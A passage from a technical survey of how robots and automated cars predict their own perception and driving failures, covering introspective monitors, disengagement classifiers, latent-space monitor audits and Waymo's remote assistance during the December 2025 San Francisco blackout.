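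They also claimed that classifiers that average in this way make better decisions when mistakes are very serious, but withdrew this claim in a corrigendum. A setting in their calibration software had prevented the support vector machines in the comparison from outputting any probability between about one in a million and 0.25%. A 0.1% chance of a pedestrian could come out as less than one in a million, and the simulated car would drive on. With the setting corrected, the differences between the classifiers were too small to affect the decisions consistently. The result with the unknown signs still stands.

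In *Bayesian Optimization Meets Laplace Approximation for Robotic Introspection*, Humt, Lee and Triebel (2020) applied the averaging idea to deep networks. They replaced a trained network's fixed weights with a probability distribution, drew 30 sets of weights from it, and averaged the predictions. On a standard set of small photographs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 4.57 to 0.18 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 93.3% to 93.6%. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so these results provide little evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar inputs.

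Daftry and colleagues had several reasons for analyzing the input image rather than the vision system's confidence. A robot has to run its vision system before it can check the system's confidence, but a monitor that analyzes the image can reject it beforehand. Such a monitor also works with any vision algorithm, since it needs the algorithm only to produce training labels. And it may be easier to tell that an image is difficult than to interpret it correctly, just as a person can tell that a photograph is too blurred to read.

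They tested this by comparing their monitor with the depth algorithm's own uncertainty, averaged over the image. The monitor was better at picking out the bad images. With a less accurate depth algorithm, this uncertainty was hardly better than chance. But the comparison favoured the monitor, because it had been trained on 50,000 labelled images, while the uncertainty estimate had not been trained on past errors.

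### Labels from the robot's own data

Humt and colleagues point out that learned failure predictors need extensive data from situations where perception fails. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes two ways for a robot to gather this data without human labelling.

One way to measure these errors is to compare sensors, as the forest drone did. If the cameras estimate that a wall is 3.0 m away and a more accurate sensor measures 2.6 m, the robot records an error of 0.4 m for that part of the image. Only a few robots in a fleet need the expensive sensor, because the trained monitor can be copied to the others. A slow algorithm that processes the same recordings overnight can also take the place of the more accurate sensor.

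The other way is to compare estimates over time. A robot that has driven past a chair has seen it from many positions and can locate it more accurately than it could at first sight. It can use the later estimate to calculate where the chair should have appeared in the first image, and treat the difference as the original error.

Both methods record small errors as well as large ones. This matters because a well-developed robot seldom crashes but makes small errors all the time, and Rabiee and Biswas argue that the same conditions cause both.

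Their first system, *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019), applied the comparison between sensors to obstacle avoidance. A small wheeled robot looked for obstacles with stereo cameras, while a Kinect depth camera supplied the reference. For points on the ground ahead, software checked whether each method found an obstacle within 10 cm. The stereo cameras could detect a real obstacle, recognise free ground, report a phantom obstacle, or miss a real one. A network then learned to predict the outcome from a small patch of the image around each point. It could therefore indicate where an error would occur and what kind it would be, whereas the forest drone's monitor gave one score for a whole image. The kind of error matters because a phantom obstacle makes the robot stop unnecessarily, while a missed one can cause a collision.

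The robot covered 1.4 km indoors and outdoors and recorded about 120,000 frames. On separate test drives, the monitor's accuracy averaged about 90% across the four outcomes. The researchers also estimated the monitor's uncertainty by running it 20 times on each patch with random parts of the network switched off. When they dropped the 30% of patches on which its answers varied most, accuracy rose above 96%. But a moving robot still has to deal with the dropped patches, which included about as many failures as successes. When the researchers grouped the predicted errors by similarity, they found two main causes: reflections and glare, and dark strips at the foot of walls.

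### A map that gives doubtful points less weight

A robot can also use predicted errors to improve its perception, without stopping or asking anyone. *IV-SLAM* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2020) did this for visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a robot uses camera images to build a map and locate itself on it. The software picks out distinctive points in each image, matches them with points already on the map, and searches for the camera position that best fits where they appear. A point's reprojection error is the distance between its expected and actual positions in the image.

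A robot can easily locate the corner of a window precisely, but a point on its own moving shadow will mislead it. Standard software ignores this difference and assumes that reprojection errors follow the same distribution for every point. IV-SLAM instead trains a network to predict a cost c between 0 and 1 for every place in the image, using the reprojection errors from earlier drives as labels. The software discards any frame in which the estimated position differs too much from the one given by a laser-based system.

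The most serious failures therefore never enter the training data. Rabiee and Biswas reply that the network can be trained without them. Points on the robot's shadow have large errors even in frames where enough good points keep the tracking accurate, and the network can learn from those frames to rate shadows as unreliable. It can then help with tracking when most of the points in view lie on a shadow.

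The software uses the predicted cost in two ways. It takes fewer points from high-cost parts of the image, and it limits the influence of any doubtful points it does take. Normally a point's penalty grows with the square of its error, so a single bad match can pull the estimated position far off. Past a threshold δ, the penalty grows only in proportion to the error. IV-SLAM sets this threshold separately for each point:

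δ = 7.82 × (1 − c) / (1 + c).

A point with a predicted cost of 0 has a threshold of 7.82. The threshold falls to 2.6 at a cost of 0.5 and to 0 at a cost of 1, so a point with a cost of 1 has no influence.

The 2023 paper compares IV-SLAM with ORB-SLAM, the widely used program it is built on. The data came from more than 7 km of real driving around a campus over a week and more than 60 km of simulated driving in a city.

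| | ORB-SLAM | IV-SLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Campus: mean distance between tracking failures | 357 m | 621 m |
| Campus: position error | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Simulated city: mean distance between tracking failures | 313 m | 450 m |
| Simulated city: position error | 18.2% | 12.3% |

The comparison of position errors, if anything, understates IV-SLAM's advantage. The researchers could measure the error only while a program was tracking, and ORB-SLAM lost track more often in the difficult places, so its average leaves out more of them. On KITTI, a public set of driving videos with few difficult scenes, both programs had an average error of 0.77%, so the predictions help mainly where the images are bad.

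Predicting which visual points are unreliable can also make tracking worse. On two simulated routes with fast turns, IV-SLAM lost track more often than ORB-SLAM. It rejected doubtful points on the asphalt, but the view was changing too quickly for it to find replacements. ORB-SLAM kept those points and continued tracking, though with large errors.

### A fairer comparison

Rabiee and Biswas also compared a monitor that reads the input with better versions of the older approach. They tested the methods on GA-Net, a deep network that estimates depth from stereo images. One version of the older approach was an ensemble, which measures uncertainty by how much three copies of GA-Net trained from different starting points disagree. The other was dropout, which runs a single copy three times with random parts switched off. The researchers tested both versions with and without tuning on recorded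 depth errors.

The task was to flag every pixel whose estimated depth was off by more than 1 m. All the methods were trained in one simulated city. The tests used new routes through that city and a residential neighbourhood that was not part of the training. The F1 score in the table combines precision (the share of flagged pixels that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong pixels that are flagged).

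| Method | F1, same city | F1, new neighbourhood | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor | 0.69 | 0.65 | 17 ms | 17 MB |
| Ensemble, tuned | 0.72 | 0.72 | 245 ms | 222 MB |
| Dropout, tuned | 0.63 | 0.67 | 245 ms | 222 MB |
| Ensemble, untuned | 0.62 | 0.49 | 245 ms | 222 MB |

The scores appear to be averages over wrong and correct pixels, since the untuned ensemble flagged almost nothing in the new neighbourhood and still scored 0.49.

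This is better evidence than the forest drone's comparison, and it doesn't support the claim that predicting failure from the input is generally more effective. The tuned ensemble was better at flagging errors, especially in the unfamiliar place. The separate monitor's probabilities fit the actual outcomes better in both places, as measured by likelihood. The monitor was also about 15 times as fast, which may make it the better choice for a small robot that can't run three copies of a large network. Daftry and colleagues themselves recommended combining the two approaches where computing power allows.

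The ensemble was badly overconfident until the researchers tuned it using recorded errors. This weakens one argument for the older approach, which is that it needs no data about failures.

### Planning a route around likely errors

A wrong depth estimate doesn't always stop a robot from reaching its goal. A phantom obstacle at the edge of a wide corridor is harmless, but the same error in a doorway can leave the robot stuck. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, therefore divide the chance of a navigation failure into two parts:

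P(failure | image) = Σ P(failure | perception errors) × P(perception errors | image),

where the sum runs over the possible perception errors. Suppose a shiny floor has an 80% chance of producing a phantom obstacle, and the robot gets stuck 50% of the time when there is one and 2% of the time otherwise. The chance of getting stuck is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 40%.

The division helps because the two parts need different amounts of data. A robot with a depth camera can record thousands of perception errors in a day, but collisions are rare and damaging. A network that learned to predict collisions directly from whole images would have few examples and might only memorise the places where they happened.

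The system, called CPIP, works as follows:

1. The map consists of places joined by stretches of path, each with a travel time and an estimated chance of failure. In a new building, the robot starts by assuming that every stretch is almost certainly safe.
2. As the robot drives, a network trained like the one in IVOA examines small patches of the camera image. It passes on those with more than a 50% chance of a depth error.
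3. One network looks at all of these patches in their original positions, with the rest of the image blanked out, and estimates the chance of each type of failure. Another looks at the patches one by one. The system accepts the estimate only if the second network also finds at least one patch likely to cause that type of failure.
4. The system updates the chance of failure for the current stretch, and the planner looks again for the route with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of recovering from failures.

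Training still relies on human operators, whose interventions mark when a navigation failure happened. But nobody has to list the possible causes in advance, the way the designers of the delivery robot's planner listed the features that might matter to a supervisor.

The update in the last step uses Bayes' rule in the form of log odds, the logarithm of the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. The new log odds are

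log odds from the current image + previous log odds − starting log odds.

If the robot starts with a 1% estimate of failure on a stretch and the networks estimate 60%, the new estimate is 60%. If the networks estimate 60% again the next time the robot takes that stretch, the estimate rises to 99.6%, because 60% is far above the 1% expected on an ordinary stretch. The rule treats the two observations as independent evidence, but two looks at the same shiny floor are hardly independent, so the robot may become too sure too quickly.

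Rabiee and colleagues compared CPIP with a planner that counts past failures on each stretch of a route, so it can avoid a place only after failing there. They tested both in a simulated urban area, a 60 m² indoor maze and a whole floor of a building, none of which had appeared in training.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with CPIP | Completed with failure counts | Unrecoverable failures avoided, CPIP | Unrecoverable failures avoided, failure counts |
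|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Building floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulated urban area | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

CPIP's caution added little time. Its average time was within 4% of that of an ideal planner that knew the true failure rates in advance, counting only the tasks that both completed. The real-world tests were small, though, with 31 tasks in total.

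In another simulated test, Rabiee and colleagues trained an ordinary network to predict navigation failures directly from whole images. It did about as well as CPIP in the training environment and much worse in the new one. This supports splitting the problem, although CPIP also required two networks to agree, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

CPIP correctly predicted more than 70% of each type of navigation failure in the new simulated environment. Most of its mistakes involved hazards that looked very different from those in the training data. CPIP can therefore handle a new building layout fairly well, as long as the shiny floors and blank walls resemble those it was trained on.

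### Errors that leave no trace in the labels

Comparing sensors reveals an error only when they disagree. Suppose a glass door stands 1.5 m ahead, and both the stereo cameras and the depth camera measure the wall behind it at 3 m. The recorded error is zero, so the door enters the training data as an example of correct perception, and the monitor learns that such doors are safe. The test data has the same flaw, so the monitor's measured accuracy won't reveal the problem.

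Comparing estimates over time misses errors that stay consistent as the robot moves. For example, the reflection in a large flat mirror looks like a real room behind the glass from every position, so later estimates agree with the earlier ones.

In some places no reference is available. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect outdoor data for IVOA only when there was little sun. They found that glare was one of the main causes of error, yet the brightest conditions were missing from both the training and the test data. A laser scanner would work in sunlight but costs much more. They suggest that a slower algorithm could supply the reference where no better sensor is available. This can help when the fast algorithm has overlooked something in the image, but the slower one can't recover detail lost to overexposure.

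A learned monitor may fail on the same images as a learned vision system, since both are neural networks that receive the same input. Rabiee and Biswas argue that the monitor has an easier job, because it only has to recognise that an image is too dark to show depth. This argument works well for images that lack information, but it is less convincing for a clear image of an unfamiliar object, which can mislead both networks. They accept that the monitor is unreliable on inputs unlike its training data, and rely on robots to keep collecting data wherever they work. They also averaged three monitors to try to improve results in the new neighbourhood, but the F1 score fell from 0.65 to 0.64. Engineers also have to retrain the monitor whenever the vision system changes, because its errors change too.

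An IVOA-style monitor can show where in the image an error is likely, but not which part of the software caused it. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) helps identify the faulty sensor or module by testing a perception system's intermediate outputs over a short window of time. Other work monitors the network's internal activations instead of the camera image. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies this approach to the road maps that a car draws as it drives, and evaluates each frame separately so that the car can reject a single bad map. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses a robot policy's uncertainty about its next movements to decide when to ask for help.

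*Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) addresses what sensors don't capture at all, such as the hidden part of a partly blocked object. Mohan notes that perception models still make overconfident guesses in these cases, which lead to planning failures. He aims to develop scene models that include what is probably present but out of sight, with realistic confidence in each part. A robot with such a model could slow down at a blind corner even though nothing is wrong with its camera image.

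## Driving systems that predict their own errors and disengagements

A car in traffic has fewer safe ways to wait out an unreliable camera than a drone, which can move sideways for a few seconds until the picture improves. Many automated cars rely on a person in the driver's seat as the fallback, and that person needs a warning early enough to take over.

### When the network and the human driver disagree

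Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the idea of scene drivability, meaning how easy a scene is for a particular driving system. Their own system was a neural network that took four frames from a roof-mounted camera, along with the car's recent speed and steering, and calculated a speed and a steering-wheel angle. The network never controlled a car. The researchers ran it on recordings of people driving in Switzerland and counted a failure whenever

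|network's angle − driver's angle| ≥ Tₐ or |network's speed − driver's speed| ≥ Tₛ.

They tried three pairs of thresholds, from a strict 5° and 2 km/h to a loose 10° and 5 km/h.

A second network of the same design learned to predict these failures from the same inputs. Its training label for each moment was "hazardous" if the driving network failed then or within the next two seconds (eight samples), and "safe" otherwise.

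The two networks needed separate training data. A driving network makes smaller errors on the examples it was trained on than on new ones, so a failure predictor trained on those same examples would have too few failures to learn from and would underestimate the risk on new roads. Hecker and colleagues therefore divided about 150,000 short sequences into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on one part and the failure predictor on another, then tested both on the third.

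In the test, the predictor handed the riskiest scenes to a human driver. The researchers compared this with handing over at regular intervals for the same total time. When the person drove 25% of the time, the predictor's "safety gain" was 19% with the strict thresholds and 154% with the loose ones. These percentages seem to compare the failures that remain. Regular handovers would leave 75% of the failures, so the predictor would have left about 63% with the strict thresholds and about 30% with the loose ones. The predictor also did better than an uncertainty estimate from dropout. Hecker and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller with the strict thresholds because noise in the recorded steering and speed then affects the labels more.

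The definition of failure is weak because it measures disagreement with one driver on one trip. The driving network failed most often at intersections, partly because it had no information about where the car was going. If it steered straight and the driver turned right, the label was "hazardous" even if both choices were safe. A predictor can therefore score well partly by recognising intersections.

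### How long a driver needs

This predictor gives at most two seconds of warning, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 28 m. The warning can be shorter, because a scene also counts as hazardous if the driving network is already failing.

Drivers may need much longer than two seconds to take over. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) cites a driving-simulator study by Merat and colleagues in which people who had not been watching the road took up to 40 seconds to regain full control. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 550 m in that time. Drivers who expected the change regained control sooner. Two seconds is of little use to someone who is reading, but a warning shorter than 40 seconds still has some value, because 40 seconds is the upper end of the range and a driver can brake long before their steering is back to normal.

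Better automation can leave drivers less prepared to take over because, as Hecker and colleagues point out, a driver who rarely has to intervene gets bored and stops paying attention. Kuhn describes research on monitoring the driver as well as the car. In one study, drivers who didn't look around at the traffic after a takeover request tended not to be ready to take control. A driverless taxi has no driver to alert, so its operator has to rely on remote staff.

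### Learning from recorded disengagements

A disengagement occurs when an automated driving system gives up control or a human driver takes over. In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues trained a classifier on recordings of past disengagements to predict new ones. It analyzed up to ten seconds of data on the car's motion and the number of objects the car had detected. Like the forest drone's monitor, the classifier uses no information about the inner workings of the system it evaluates.

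No public collection of such recordings existed, so the group used data from BMW's development vehicles. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* used over 2,600 disengagements from more than six months of test drives. Its classifier analyzed sequences of planned trajectories, the paths the car's planner had laid out for the next stretch of road. It did slightly better than earlier predictors that used similarly compact data.

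Camera images turned out to be more informative than either kind of compact data. Kuhn's dissertation gives these average accuracies:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vehicle state (speed, steering, accelerations, rate of turn) | 78.8% |
| Planned trajectories | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three combined | 89.1% |

*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State* (2022) explains why combining inputs helps. A crowded intersection appears in the camera image several seconds before the car reaches it, while sudden braking or swerving shows up in the vehicle's state just before a disengagement. The paper's system averages the failure probabilities from an image classifier and a state classifier. On 14 hours of automated driving, it predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a false alarm rate of 20%.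 Kuhn's combined system, which also uses planned trajectories, caught over 86% of failures at seven seconds, with a false alarm rate below 15%.

That is much more warning than two seconds, but the false alarms would be a problem in daily use. Suppose the car checks each consecutive ten-second stretch of driving. An hour without any trouble contains 360 stretches, so a false alarm rate of 15% would produce 54 false alerts. Many would probably come in clusters, for instance on a busy street, but a driver who heard them every few minutes would soon start to ignore them.

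Kuhn also describes an earlier approach by Fridman and colleagues, who ran Tesla's Autopilot alongside a separate steering network and treated disagreement between the two as a warning. They predicted Autopilot disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kuhn's because the two studies used different data. The method also needs two good driving systems that work in different ways.

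A fleet makes it easier to collect training examples. In a press release, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2021) explains that every critical situation on a test drive becomes a new example, and that central storage lets each vehicle benefit from the whole fleet's data. TUM also acknowledges that the classifier can predict only kinds of situation that have come up before.

### Who ended the automated driving?

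*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of disengagement. The car starts a passive disengagement after it detects a fault or a dangerous situation. In an active disengagement, the driver takes over although the car has detected nothing wrong. The distinction matters for training because the two kinds of label carry different information.

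A classifier trained on passive disengagements learns to predict the car's own alarms. This can give the driver more time, but the labels leave out dangers that the car never detects. A classifier trained on active disengagements learns when drivers step in, much as the delivery robot learned from its supervisor's reactions. Drivers sometimes take over because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic or because the ride is uncomfortable. If neither the driver nor the car notices a danger and nothing happens, the recording counts as successful driving. The BMW work counts both kinds of disengagement as failures, so its accuracy figures measure how well it predicts disengagements, which don't always coincide with danger.

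The same ambiguity affects public statistics. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, California required companies testing automated cars to report their disengagements, and it published the reports. Disengagements are far more common than serious crashes, so they give more data for comparing companies, but their rate per mile also depends on how readily safety drivers take over. If the same software drove two cars for 10,000 miles each, and a nervous safety driver took over 20 times while a relaxed one took over five times, one car would look four times as good as the other. A company could also improve its figures by telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in.

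A decline in disengagements can mislead even when it is reported honestly. As the software improves, safety drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so they miss some occasions when they should take over. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted statistical models to 51 months of disengagement data from Waymo, the robotaxi company. They found the models useful for planning further road tests but argued against using them to decide whether a car is safe. A software update can make the car more dangerous, and a forecast based on earlier versions won't reflect this until new failures occur.

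### Monitors that learn only from normal driving

Predictors trained on past failures need recordings that may not exist for conditions the car has never driven in. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a monitor trained only on normal driving. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on images of sunny roads rebuilds those images well and images of foggy roads badly. SelfOracle measures the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.

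To choose an alarm threshold, the researchers fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. In their example, the fitted curve has a mean of about 0.038. To limit false alarms to 1% of normal images, they set the threshold at about 0.065, the value above which 1% of the distribution lies. While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the error over several frames so that one odd image doesn't set off an alarm.

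Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle with three lane-keeping networks in the Udacity driving simulator, adding darkness, rain, fog and snow. An alarm counted as correct if it came in a three-second window that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. Their best version gave these results:

| Intended false alarm rate | Crashes and road departures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions |
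|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% detection rate with a false alarm rate of 1%, but the detailed results don't support that combination. At the 5% setting, SelfOracle raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones in the altered conditions, so only 28% of its alarms were correct.

SelfOracle could predict some failures six seconds ahead, although Stocco and Calzana warn that the design of the test may have made this easier. The simulated weather changed gradually, so the images were already unusual long before the car left the road, and SelfOracle may have raised early alarms simply because it was foggy.

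An autoencoder also has no access to the network that steers the car. If that network has a fault, the car can drive off a sunny road while the reconstruction error stays low. Later monitors therefore use information from the driving network. One, ThirdEye, computes attention maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most influence the network's steering. It raises an alarm when the maps change in unusual ways. Other monitors estimate the network's uncertainty from the spread of steering angles across an ensemble or across repeated runs with dropout.

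*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared these approaches in the Udacity simulator. The tests contained 265 failures, some in bad weather and others in sunshine with deliberately flawed driving networks. The table gives averages over three sets of tests, for warnings one and three seconds before a failure.

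| Monitor | Failures predicted, 1 s | Failures predicted, 3 s | Alarms that were correct, 1 s | Alarms that were correct, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 84% | 100% | 89% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 84% | 81% | 71% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 83% | 39% | 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 67% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 82% | 25% | 24% |

SelfOracle predicted 95% of the failures in extreme weather but only 57% of those caused by flawed networks. This gap is expected, because SelfOracle analyzes only the image. The ensemble of five was also the fastest, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. Ensembles were much slower than a separate monitor in the stereo-depth tests described earlier, but the steering networks here were small, under 5 MB each.

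The alarm figures overstate how well the monitors would work on real roads. For each monitor, Grewal and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on these same tests. These thresholds were meant to give a false alarm rate in normal driving of 0.1% for the ensembles, 1% for dropout and SelfOracle, and 5% for ThirdEye. The simulated cars also failed very often, which raises the share of alarms that are correct. And the networks only had to keep the cars on a track at up to 30 mph, which is much simpler than driving through city traffic.

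*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that gives the driving network a mirror image of the camera picture. If the original picture produces a steering angle of 10° to the left, the mirrored one should produce about 10° to the right, and a large mismatch suggests that the network is unreliable. Other versions make the picture slightly darker or blurrier and check that the steering hardly changes. The monitor needs only one extra run of the driving network and no access to the network's inner workings. On a small physical rover that followed coloured tape, it detected up to 65% of external problems, such as a degraded image, and all of the flawed networks. Ayerdi and colleagues found it as good as or better than SelfOracle, an ensemble and dropout.

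### Does a monitor need to look inside the network?

Many recent monitors use a network's internal activations. It seems reasonable to expect these to contain signs of trouble that are missing from the final output. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, from September 2026, tests this on two published driving networks. LaneSegNet uses seven cameras to map the lanes around a car. VAD plans where the car should be at six moments over the next three seconds.

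The researchers left both networks unchanged and trained probes, small classifiers that take the activations as input and predict whether the output will be wrong. A lane map counted as wrong if its lanes were on average more than 0.5 m from the real ones, and a plan counted as wrong if it was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path. They then trained similar classifiers without the activations. For LaneSegNet, these used 167 features of the finished map, such as lane length, curvature, output confidence and duplicate lanes. For VAD, they used 24 numbers that described the planned path, the car's current motion and the driving command, such as "turn left". A final set of classifiers used the activations together with these features or numbers.

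| Information available to the monitor | AUROC, lane maps | AUROC, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs (plus vehicle state and command for plans) | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

The activations predicted failure, but the outputs and vehicle state predicted it better, and adding the activations to them gave no statistically significant gain. Reporting only the result for the activations would have overstated the case for monitoring them. For the lane maps, adding them changed the AUROC by −0.0135, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.035 to +0.008. When the researchers repeated the training with five random starting points, the average change was +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to +0.027, so a small benefit is still possible. Combining the scores of two separate monitors, instead of feeding all the data into one, raised the AUROC by 0.007,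 which was also too little to distinguish from zero.

The result depends on giving the monitor without activations enough information. In a related test that also counted collisions as failures, the car's motion and command gave an AUROC of 0.753, the planned path and command gave 0.815, and the activations gave 0.844. But the motion, path and command together gave 0.900. Testing only one of the weaker combinations would have led researchers to conclude that the activations were needed.

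The audit also tested the idea behind SelfOracle, that unfamiliar inputs signal failure, by measuring how unusual each set of activations was compared with the training data. For LaneSegNet, the best of these novelty scores had an AUROC of 0.729. For VAD, the scores had AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526, which is close to guessing. These tests used ordinary driving data without artificial fog or snow, so they show that VAD often fails in familiar-looking scenes, but not how well novelty scores would work in unfamiliar ones.

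### Was the comparison circular?

The test on plans could favour a monitor that takes the planned path as input, because the failure label is the distance between that path and the human driver's. Such a monitor might learn, for example, that people rarely drive as fast as a certain kind of plan requires, without learning anything about danger.

To check this, the researchers defined two failure labels that the monitor without activations couldn't calculate, because it had no data on other road users or the road edge. The first applies when the planned path brings the car within 1 m of another vehicle or a pedestrian. The second applies when the planned path touches the road edge at a moment when the human driver's path does not.

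For near approaches, the activations gave an AUROC of 0.705 and the other information gave 0.703. For contact with the road edge, the activations gave 0.780, the other information 0.818, and both together 0.802. These results make it unlikely that circularity explains the whole result, but the check is incomplete. The planned path is still part of both labels, and the detailed results include a combined monitor only for the road edge. The monitors were also weakest at predicting near approaches, the failure most closely related to a collision, with a modest AUROC of about 0.70.

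In another test, a failure meant that the planned direction of travel differed from the driver's by more than 10° at the end of the three seconds. A monitor using the activations reached an AUROC of 0.910, but one using only the driving command reached 0.795. These failures are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor can score well just by recognising turns. Among sharply curved paths, where a useful monitor would have to tell good turns from bad ones, all the monitors performed close to chance.

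### How far the result reaches

The audit covered only two networks on two standard data sets, so it doesn't show that internal activations are useless for monitoring. The probes were small and used compressed summaries of the activations, so a larger monitor might find information that they missed. The data set used for VAD, nuScenes, may also make the alternative look unusually strong. Earlier researchers found that a planner could do well on nuScenes using little more than the car's own motion, which suggests that many of its scenes are easy to predict without looking at the road. The audit didn't test how the monitors compare when the weather, city or cameras change.

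The results do support the narrower claim that a high AUROC from activations doesn't show that a monitor needs them. The researchers recommend comparing every activation-based monitor with a strong baseline that uses only the outputs and the system's state, then adding the activations to that baseline and measuring the difference. The same comparison would be useful for the probes that engineers now attach to robot-arm policies.

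These tests used recorded scenes, and neither network controlled a car. A bad plan could not change what happened next, so the monitors never had to predict a collision that the planner had caused.

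## Waymo's robotaxis and the remote staff they ask for help

A model that predicts disengagements can warn a human driver, but a robotaxi doesn't have one. When the software in one of Waymo's cars can't resolve a question about the road, it can ask a staff member in another city or country. Waymo has thousands of cars in ordinary traffic, so its record shows what can go wrong when robots ask for help outside an experiment.

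### How a car asks for advice

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a vehicle operating without a driver (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff, called agents, don't watch the cars continuously. The car sends a specific request, an agent replies, and the driving software can use or reject the advice.

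Some requests are yes-or-no questions about what the car has detected. Agents can also suggest where a car should go. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the side of the road, according to the NTSB. The software still does the steering and braking. This is usual in the industry, although Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on questions to seven companies.

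Waymo's post doesn't explain how the software decides it needs help. A request might come from a learned failure score, a fixed rule such as "confirm before crossing at a dark traffic light", or both. Outsiders therefore can't evaluate the cars' self-assessment the way researchers evaluate a published monitor.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of its agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. One agent for every 43 cars can be enough if the cars need help at different times, but some have to wait if more than about 2.3% of them request it at once.

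Waymo gives the median one-way network delay as about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These figures exclude the time an agent needs to look at the scene and answer, and any time the car spends waiting for a free agent. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but they acknowledge that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. A quarter-second delay usually matters little if the car has already stopped, but a wait of several minutes can matter.

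### What the car does while it waits

Waymo classifies its cars as Level 4 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. Within the areas and conditions it was designed for, a Level 4 car must handle its own failures and come to a safe, stable stop without a person. Engineers call this state a minimal risk condition. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often reach this state by pulling off to the side of the road when they can't reach remote staff in time. His staff object that this assumes the car can get off the road without advice.

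Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that there should be a minimum standard for what counts as an acceptable stop. He would call a car Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for advice. If it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. Level 3 is for cars that still need a person ready to take over.

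### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark on major roads, police directed traffic, and the city advised residents to stay at home.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the software sometimes asks an agent to confirm that its choice is the safest. With so many lights out, these requests came in a burst, and agents fell behind. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

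Smith describes pictures in which robotaxis appeared to have stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, with some blocking others. Waymo suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. But Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars made, how long they waited or how many got stuck, so it is hard to tell how often the system failed.

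Before Waymo published its account, Smith had suggested that the power cut might have disabled wireless communications, that the cars might have rejected everything the agents recommended, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account points to a backlog, but it doesn't settle whether bad sorting made it worse, for example because agents answered a car in the middle of a jam before the car blocking it.

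### Why sensible questions can fail together

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a city has 300 robotaxis and 10 agents, and each request takes an agent one minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour. The agents then get five requests a minute, so they are busy half the time and cars rarely wait.

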